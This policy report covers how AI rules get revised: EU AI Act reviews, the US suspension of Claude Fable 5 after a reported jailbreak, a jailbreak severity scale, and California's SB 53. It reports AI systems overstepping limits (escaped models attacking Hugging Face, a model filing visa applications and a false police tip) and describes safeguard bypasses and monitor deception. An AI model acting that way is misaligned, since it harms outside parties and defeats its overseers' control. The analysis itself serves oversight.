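The yearly assessments have had little evidence from enforcement to use, since the duties for Annex III systems will not begin until December 2027. The broader reviews face a similar problem because the Omnibus delayed the duties but not the review date. The Commission must report by 2 August 2028 on whether Annex III needs new areas. On that date, the Annex III duties will have applied for only eight months, the Annex I duties will just be starting, and some sandboxes will only just be submitting their first reports. The next report on the same question is not due until 2032,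 so a first review based on little evidence could leave the areas unexamined for years unless the Commission acts sooner.

### How the Act compares with other EU laws

An academic comparison of eight EU digital laws checked the text of each against 14 criteria, in four groups, to examine how well each law is designed to change. The EU passed all eight between 2022 and 2024, and they cover subjects such as AI, online platforms, data sharing, microchips and cybersecurity.

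| Group | What the criteria cover | Result for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (3 criteria) | Duty to collect data, real-time data, machine-readable data | Some yearly reports, but no real-time monitoring and little machine-readable data |
| Triggers (3) | Set indicators, a review timetable, whether a review is compulsory | Strong, with defined indicators and separate timetables for different parts |
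| Adaptation (4) | The procedure for changes, the Commission's own powers, which parts can change and in which direction | Commission can amend annexes, but core definitions need legislation |
| Learning (4) | Bodies that propose changes, who can start a revision, consultation, impact assessment | Strong on expert bodies and consultation, but only the Commission can start a revision |

The Act does better than most of the other laws in the comparison. It is one of only two with a developed set of indicators for its own review. Another strength, according to the comparison, is that the AI Office, the AI Board and an advisory forum can pass lessons from enforcement to the people who revise the rules. The AI Board may recommend changes, including to the lists of high-risk systems and prohibited practices.

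However, the comparison measures what the laws provide for, so a review clause can score well before anyone has carried out a review. The record of US agencies that promised regular reviews is a reason for caution. The indicators also have limited use. Article 112 requires the Commission to look at the resources of national authorities, the fines they impose, the state of standards and the number of companies entering the market. These describe how the law is being administered, but none measures how often an AI control fails, which a regulator would need to know before tightening a requirement for human oversight or robustness.

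In all eight laws, only the Commission can start a revision. National authorities and expert bodies can advise it but cannot oblige it to start one. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues likewise describe the Commission as the only actor with the legal power to adapt the Act. This is partly because the EU's treaties reserve nearly all proposals for new laws to the Commission. A law could still give others the right to demand a review, and the comparison suggests giving that right to countries that together have at least 35% of the EU's population. It also recommends numerical triggers that would start a review automatically, and a duty on the regulator either to propose a change or to explain why none is needed.

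That duty to explain would probably bring the most benefit with the fewest drawbacks. The Commission would still make the decision, but it would have to answer warnings from a sandbox or the scientific panel. Automatic triggers are harder to design. For example, a trigger based on the number of reported incidents would penalize companies that report well and could encourage them to report less.

### From a company's test to a European rule

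Deckenbrunnen and colleagues propose making technical sandboxes the main source of evidence for revising the Act. These sandboxes are shared environments for testing properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias. Companies could use the same methods when they assess their own systems, take part in a regulatory sandbox, or undergo an outside conformity assessment. Authorities could then combine results from many companies, which would help because a single result rarely justifies changing a rule.

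Buscemi and colleagues add a process called MARLA ("Map, Assess, Report, Learn, Adapt"). A company and its advisers turn a legal duty into a test, run it, and report the result in a comparable form. Authorities combine the lessons from many reports and use them to revise guidance, standards or the law. The process would also apply to conformity assessments. A company could state in its paperwork where a requirement was unclear or where no adequate test existed, and national authorities could pass recurring problems on to the Commission. One co-author works at the AI Office, which would have to use the process.

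They tried the early stages with a bank in Luxembourg, which wanted to know whether its customer service chatbot treated people fairly. Staff who dealt with customers every day helped expand the list of sensitive categories from seven to eleven and wrote more than 100 test cases in English, French and German. Thousands of runs revealed no overt discrimination. But the chatbot's safety filters sometimes refused a request that mentioned one community and accepted a similar request that mentioned another. The bank decided to adjust the filters.

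Other companies with similar chatbots may well have the same fault, but the finding was not shared outside the bank. The fault was not serious enough to trigger the Act's formal reporting duties. A voluntary, anonymous register of such findings would let standards bodies look for patterns without treating every minor fault as an incident.

Another pilot followed an Italian start-up, Covenance, whose AI agent helps companies assess data protection risks. Legal experts from an EU project played the national authority. In tests, the system was initially vulnerable to jailbreaks and performed differently in English, Italian and French. The start-up responded by adding safeguards and promising to test in every language it would offer. It had to pay the full cost of running the model during the tests, which limited how many tests the researchers could run. If that is common, evidence from sandboxes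 will mostly reflect the products of companies that can afford thorough testing.

Buscemi and colleagues propose that the authority pass this finding to the AI Office, which could consider sharing the costs or changing the conditions for taking part. They acknowledge that their pilots only illustrate the process and do not show that it improves results. They could not try the part that matters most for changing rules, because no national authority took part and no European body had to respond. They expect a new standard or an amendment to the Act to take years, so the reports would need to record which version the company tested and which findings are likely to apply to later versions.

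## The US withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, before the European Commission had its enforcement powers, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models three days after their release. Researchers had reported a way to bypass the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5, and the Commerce Department responded with an export-control order. Anthropic put the model back on sale 19 days later with a new classifier.

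The other model, Claude Mythos 5, is built on the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers it better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The company gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added much stronger protection against its use in cyberattacks.

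### From release to withdrawal

The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

| Date | Event | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary testing | −7 |
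| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 0 |
| 12 June | Commerce issues its directive, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone | 3 |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the directive | 7 |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government | 14 |
| 26 June | Commerce allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 | 17 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 21 |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide | 22 |

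Anthropic gave the government a preview of the model before release, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials also heard of jailbreaks by several other companies, and that the directive came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

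The directive required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for Americans as well. A narrower order might have been possible. Since July, an older model, Opus 4.8, has answered any request to Fable 5 that a classifier blocks. Commerce could have asked Anthropic to treat every cybersecurity request this way and leave the rest of the service running, although ordinary programming overlaps so much with security work that the two would have been hard to separate.

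Mythos 5 returned first, for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, even though it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5. The government knew who these users were, so it could rely on vetting them. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its safety depended much more on the classifiers.

### What the bypass proved

The government was concerned about future jailbreaks as well as the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's findings convinced officials that jailbreaks giving access to dangerous capabilities were about to appear. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between the public and Mythos 5's abilities, so a small bypass could have been an early sign of a larger one.

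Anthropic replied that the bypass gave users nothing new. It ran the same tasks on weaker models and found that many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, at least eight including its small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the demonstration.

The comparison is good evidence of what Amazon's researchers obtained, and anyone with their report could repeat it. It is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further. Anthropic also pointed out that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June, but the public had had access to the model for only three of the 21 days since its release.

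Anthropic designed its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A minor jailbreak gets a request through that margin without reaching the behaviour the classifiers are meant to stop. A narrow harmful jailbreak produces one kind of dangerous output, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic categorized Amazon's finding as minor. The distinction is useful for regulators because "someone has bypassed the safeguards" can describe anything from a model answering a harmless request that would normally be blocked to a model helping with every stage of an attack.

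### CAISI's tests and the new classifier

The Commerce Department's CAISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024 under voluntary arrangements, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank. After the directive, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement applied to the old safeguards, it weakens the case for the withdrawal. Anthropic's announcement gives no scores, methods or test dates, so outsiders cannot check the judgement or tell whether the Commerce Secretary could have known of it on 12 June.

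The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. This is a strong result against a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If 1% of attempts succeeded and each was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The real risk is probably lower, because Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs, and it also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. But the percentage applies only to the technique Amazon reported. A regulator would also want to know how the classifier performs against variations on it.

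The new classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Nearly all programming requests are harmless, so even a small increase in the error rate affects many people. If users made 10 million such requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of them, it would interrupt 50,000 a day. Opus 4.8 would still answer those requests, but less well. According to CyberScoop, some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work, and the new classifier probably made this worse.

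### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed letter", a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

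Both grounds were open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before claimed that giving someone access to an AI model was an export. In three of its advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had treated remote use of software as outside the export rules, and a bill to extend those rules to remote access was still before Congress. The directive also applied to every foreign national, although the military intelligence rule names particular countries.

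Harvard Law Review examines whether access to a model counts as a "release" of technology. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The government could argue that access is nearly as good as having the weights, because a rival can train its own model on many answers from the original, a practice called distillation. But the export rules don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as a release, even though people can work backwards from the program to something like its source code.

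The customer that sued, Legion LegalTech, has employees in Canada and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It was not certain to win, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) points out. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the suit began, so courts may not decide whether it had exceeded its powers until it imposes similar controls again.

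### The case for and against an emergency order

An export lawyer, Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the best argument for the directive: stop the possible harm first and settle the technical facts afterwards. A company can restore a model within a day, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. Suppose *p* is the chance that leaving the model available leads to a serious attack before the facts are clear, *H* is the cost of that attack, and *C* is the cost of the suspension. Suspending the model is worthwhile if

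*p* × *H* > *C*.

If the suspension costs $200 million and *p* is 1%, the attack would have to cost more than $20 billion to justify the suspension. Officials who had just read Amazon's report could reasonably have believed that such an attack was possible. But *p* changes with the evidence, and Amazon's finding became a much weaker reason to keep Fable 5 off the market once it was clear that weaker models could do the same. Since those models were already on sale, the government could probably have made the comparison within days. An order that expired after a week unless Commerce gave new reasons would have fitted this argument better than one that lasted until the two sides reached an agreement.

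Defenders can also argue that the government had no better tool. Congress had not given any agency the power to suspend a dangerous model, and testing under the new executive order was voluntary. Mayer Brown says the models' reported offensive abilities give the security concern a factual basis, and notes that Commerce could still write more tailored controls later. Even *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a strongly critical piece from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

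Critics mainly complain that nobody could have predicted the decision. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and because it came after customers had begun to rely on the model. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". This is an acute problem of legal certainty, because companies had no standard to prepare for.

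The government also singled out one company. The libertarian Cato Institute argues that if such restrictions were lawful and necessary, they should have covered similar models from other developers. In July the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four models under the same conditions. Testers bypassed those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but not those of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The comparison suggests that the June order did not target the industry's weakest safeguards, although Fable 5 had its new classifier by July and a bypass matters less on a less capable model.

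Critics had reason to suspect the government's motives because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to using export controls selectively against a disfavoured firm without published criteria. The directive followed a specific report within days, which fits a real security concern, but published criteria would have let outsiders judge for themselves.

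Future reporting is also at risk. If a report of a minor bypass can take a product off the market worldwide, developers have a reason to discourage outsiders from looking for bypasses, and competitors have a reason to exaggerate any they find.

The order was an extremely fast feedback link. At AISI's February doubling time, models' ability at cybersecurity tasks grows by only about 1.5% in three days. But much of that speed came from the lack of a procedure. Amazon's result reached senior officials through informal contacts, no rule specified which results called for action, and the decision changed one company's position. The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive nearly as quickly, but its rules define what it must find first. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a similar power for AI. The government could temporarily restrict a model, but it would have to disclose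 its action and defend it in court, and Congress could override it.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

An emergency power also needs a threshold, and Anthropic proposed one in its announcement of 30 June. The company had begun drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It published an early version within days, Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

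The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the points. If it scores zero on capability gain, they stop there and rate it CJS-0. They may raise the final level, for example when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it.

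The two findings below are invented. For simplicity, the example scores every criterion from 0 to 4 and uses equal bands instead of Anthropic's. A total of 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 8 is medium, 9 to 12 is high, and 13 to 16 is critical.

| Criterion | Question | Narrow finding | Broad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | 1 (slightly) | 4 (it speeds up even experts) |
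| Breadth | On how many targets or tasks does it work? | 1 (one type of flaw) | 4 (most types of attack) |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort does an attack then take? | 1 (many skilled attempts) | 3 (a few attempts) |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | 0 (one trusted researcher knows it) | 1 (finding it takes specialists weeks) |
| **Total and level** | | **3, low (CJS-1)** | **12, high (CJS-3)** |

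A score can change even if the model doesn't. If someone posted the broad technique online, its discoverability score would rise from 1 to 4 and its total score to 15, which is critical.

Government and industry could attach a response to each level before anyone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. A fuller agreement might look like this:

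| Level | What the developer does | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | Records the finding | Nothing |
| CJS-1 | Fixes it within 30 days | Receives a monthly summary |
| CJS-2 | Fixes it within seven days | Has CAISI test the fix |
| CJS-3 | Blocks the technique within 24 hours or disables the affected functions | Has CAISI confirm the score within two days |
| CJS-4 | Disables the affected functions at once | May suspend the model for seven days, renewable with published reasons |

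Under these rules, the narrow finding would lead to a routine update. The broad finding would give the developer a day to act, and the government could suspend the model only if it reached CJS-4. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's finding would score zero on capability gain and require no action.

That result is convenient for Anthropic, which led the drafting, so an independent body should do the scoring. CAISI would be a natural choice. It could also keep a current record of what widely available models can do, so that assessors could judge capability gain within hours instead of running new comparisons during a crisis.

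Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools has a deeper weakness. Anthropic illustrates the measure with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The lower score makes sense when defenders have had time to repair their systems. But if several developers release equally dangerous models within a few weeks, a jailbreak of any one of them would offer little gain over the others, so its score would fall even as the danger to the public rose.

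Simply adding the scores can also mislead. Under the example's bands, a well-known and easy jailbreak that works on everything but barely helps anyone would score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13 and count as critical, and assessors could not lower that rating. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help against a single target but is secret and hard to use would score only 4, although assessors could raise its level. Giving capability gain more weight would reduce both problems.

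### From draft to industry proposal

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that this rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. It therefore overlaps with at least three of Anthropic's four criteria.

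The idea has moved from a few companies to a wider industry group in about four months, but it is still a proposal. The scale would help developers decide what to fix first even if no government used it. It could prevent another decision like June's only if the government adopted it or committed to responses based on it.

A scale also works only if people report what they find. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, and that AI needs the kind of disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. Anthropic has opened a programme for reports about Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws. This helps with one company's model, but researchers may need to report a technique that works on several models to all their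 developers at once.

### The August testing framework

The government's own threshold comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models qualify. The process that led to the order began in April, when Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model.

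The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks, but CAISI has more experience testing commercial models and discussing the results publicly. Giving the decision to an intelligence agency makes it less likely that outsiders will see the evidence behind it.

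A White House official said the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration did not publish the text. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

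The order classifies only the benchmarking process. Secrecy is easy to justify for the test questions, since published questions could leak into training data and a detailed list of dangerous tasks could help attackers. The order does not require the government to hide the procedure, such as how long officials have to respond or what follows a worrying result. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that the public does not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating developers can still share their models with foreign governments. The rules on sharing could affect how early bodies such as AISI get to test American models.

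Officials can revise a secret threshold as soon as test results suggest they should, without a public consultation, but outsiders cannot tell whether or why they have done so. If officials published the general method, the date of each revision and a short reason for it, outsiders could follow the changes without seeing the test questions.

### Whether voluntary testing amounts to licensing

The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. The R Street Institute calls the Fable directive the preclearance system that the order disclaimed. In a strict legal sense, the directive is compatible with the order, since the clause limits only what that section authorises and the order leaves agencies' existing powers alone. But developers now know that declining the voluntary process does not protect them from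 a compulsory order.

Within days of the directive, the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. OpenAI's next release fits that prediction. On 26 June the company said it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and that these powers amount to licensing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar language when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

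Defenders can reply that OpenAI agreed to the request and called it a short-term step. No law requires developers to hold a licence, and early testing gives the government time to patch important systems before attackers get the same tools. The James Madison Institute supports voluntary sharing with CAISI because such sharing needs no new law, and warns that a formal gatekeeper would become a political tool.

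The argument for calling it licensing is more convincing, at least for models with strong hacking abilities, because a developer that refuses a request now faces a credible threat. However, two cases in one month are limited evidence, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution. A proper licensing law would at least give developers published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Part of what such a system requires may already exist. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would need a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities.

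### Incident reporting since October

The administration made a broader demand in the autumn, again in response to an incident at Anthropic. On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

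Five days later the task force declared that AI companies must immediately report incidents involving their models and repair the harm. It called the process "not optional" in its statement, which *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces in full. Anthropic had just disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

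The demand applies to all AI companies, but the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. It also did not define an incident or set a deadline more specific than "immediately". Anthropic discovered these events in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, up to five months after the first application. A fixed deadline would have made clear whether Anthropic reported the events soon enough after discovering them. The longer delay, before the discovery, occurred because the company did not notice what its model had done, so faster reporting would not have shortened it.

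The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October. It assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules. It has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle the government's approach. In the meantime, the federal duty to report rests on a statement and on companies' fear of what the government might do to them, whereas California's reporting duty is law.

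## California's frontier AI law: incident reports and yearly revision

A California law known as SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to report serious incidents since January 2026. Each year the state's emergency services office must summarise the incidents, and the state's technology department must advise on whether the law's definitions need updating to fit the technology. In the summer of 2026, AI models escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems, and the state concluded that the law did not require the best-known case to be reported. Lawmakers introduced a much stricter bill that December, before the first yearly advice was due.

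### Trust but verify

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for a new approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they produced, recommended "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their safety measures, but they must disclose what they do and what they find so that others can check it.

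This is a response to the evidence dilemma. If a state had required developers to filter out dangerous keywords in 2023, it would have mandated a control that users can bypass by rephrasing a request. If it had waited for proof of which controls work, it would have had no rules when models began breaking into other companies' systems. A disclosure law is a middle course that does less harm than a detailed safety standard if it turns out to be wrong, and it produces the evidence that a better standard would need. The Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a first step that should inform later policy.

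Some people who are wary of regulation support this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But disclosure eases the dilemma only if the evidence arrives, somebody checks it, and the law then changes. SB 53 is much stronger on getting the evidence than on checking it or changing the law in response.

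### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It imposes its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

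The table follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Step | Who acts | When | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developer | Review at least yearly | Yes, the developer must publish it and comply with it |
| Change to the framework | Large developer | Publish within 30 days | Must give reasons, but needs no approval |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | By the time it releases a model | Must publish |
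| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developer | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | Must send it to the emergency services office |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Must report |
| Review of incident reports | Emergency services office | No deadline | Must review them, but need not respond |
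| Anonymised summary of incidents | Emergency services office | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Must produce it, but nobody has to act on it |
| Advice on definitions | Technology department | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Must give advice, which the Legislature may ignore |

Under the law, only developers are required to change how they handle AI. The state's duties are to read, summarise and recommend.

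The safety framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and what leads it to revise the framework. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, objects that the law sets no minimum standard. A company could write that it considers these risks unimportant and does almost nothing about them. It could also drop a promise by publishing a new version of the framework. ARI adds that without outside verification, the state would probably enforce the law only in egregious cases.

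The law has some means of exposing a company that misleads the public. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, allows the Attorney General to seek civil penalties, and protects employees who report violations. A company that weakens its framework must also publicly explain why, which could embarrass it. These measures work best when a company breaks its commitments, and do little if the commitments were inadequate to begin with.

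The yearly cycle is slow even when everyone does their part. Suppose a developer discovered on 1 March 2026 that a model had deceived its monitoring system. It would have to report this by 16 March. The case would then enter the anonymised summary in January 2027. If the Legislature passed an amendment that year, the change would normally apply from 1 January 2028, 22 months after the discovery. At AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months, models' ability at cybersecurity tasks would grow by a factor of

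2^(22/4.7) ≈ 26.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 had stronger links between evidence and rules. According to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, one would have let the Attorney General adjust the compute threshold, but the final version left the technology department to recommend legislation. Another draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed that July, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030. The Legislature had a respectable reason to keep control of the threshold, because moving it brings new companies under the law. But it could have delegated a limited power instead, for example by allowing changes only within a fixed range and after public notice.

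### The first year

Little is public about what developers reported in 2026. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public records law, and the first official summary was not due before January 2027. Confidentiality should make companies more candid, and it keeps details of a weakness away from attackers, but it also kept outsiders from knowing how many reports, if any, the state received in the first year.

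The law's main test was the attack on Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models, which OpenAI itself disclosed. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. But Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who later introduced the new bill, considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year was reportable.

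The definition of a "critical safety incident" explains the difficulty. It covers four kinds of event:

- **Stolen or altered weights:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

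Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face attack, which rules out the first and third categories, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe, so only deception could apply. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer who says that hundreds of agents coordinated and got around security controls. But a model can defeat a technical barrier without deceiving its developer, and the parties could also argue about what the test was designed to provoke and how much the episode raised the risk of a catastrophe. The visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted to the State Department would probably have fallen outside the definition too, since they injured no one.

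SB 53 mostly let developers decide whether to report near misses like these. The state and the public learned of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and a company that didn't disclose a similar escape might not have broken any reporting rule.

The Carnegie report, published in November, found that California needs better capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting by developers of serious incidents, and preparation for "recursive self-improvement", in which AI automates the research that produces more capable AI. Ziosi and the other authors know the system well, and two have since joined organisations involved in it, one the state's emergency services office and the other Anthropic. Their judgement on incidents is hard to dispute after the summer's events. The lack of evaluation capacity may be harder to fix, because a better definition of an incident would bring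 in more reports without giving the state anyone able to check them.

### From an incident to a bill

The response to the Hugging Face attack was quick for legislation, and it did not go through SB 53's own revision process.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the attack |
| August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September | Newsom signs an executive order on AI safety |
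| 10 November | The Carnegie report appears |
| 18 November | The state publishes *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* |
| 7 December | Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1 |

Companies rarely ask for stricter rules after their own accident, as OpenAI did. It wanted California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Newsom's September order came amid alarm over rogue AI and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch", according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order also convened four outside experts to advise on updating the state's laws.

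The resulting report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends wider incident reporting and authority to order immediate emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

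The bill followed OpenAI's disclosure by about five months. This feedback link was real but informal, since it depended on a voluntary disclosure, heavy press coverage and a governor willing to reconsider his veto. A technical finding that alarmed experts but got little press coverage might have had to wait for the yearly advice.

### The threshold of 10²⁶

Three days before Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill, Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that SB 53's compute threshold was out of date. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had used less than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that better algorithms had contributed more than additional computation to recent progress, and that outside estimates of the company's training compute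 had typically been too high.

If those figures count computation as SB 53 does, the law left out some of the most capable models in the world. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer, because a company gains that status by training, or starting to train, a single model above the computation threshold. But the duties to publish a transparency report and to report incidents apply to its frontier models. For a model below the threshold, the law only encourages a company to report incidents. Anthropic may publish the same information anyway, but the state would again be relying on voluntary disclosure.

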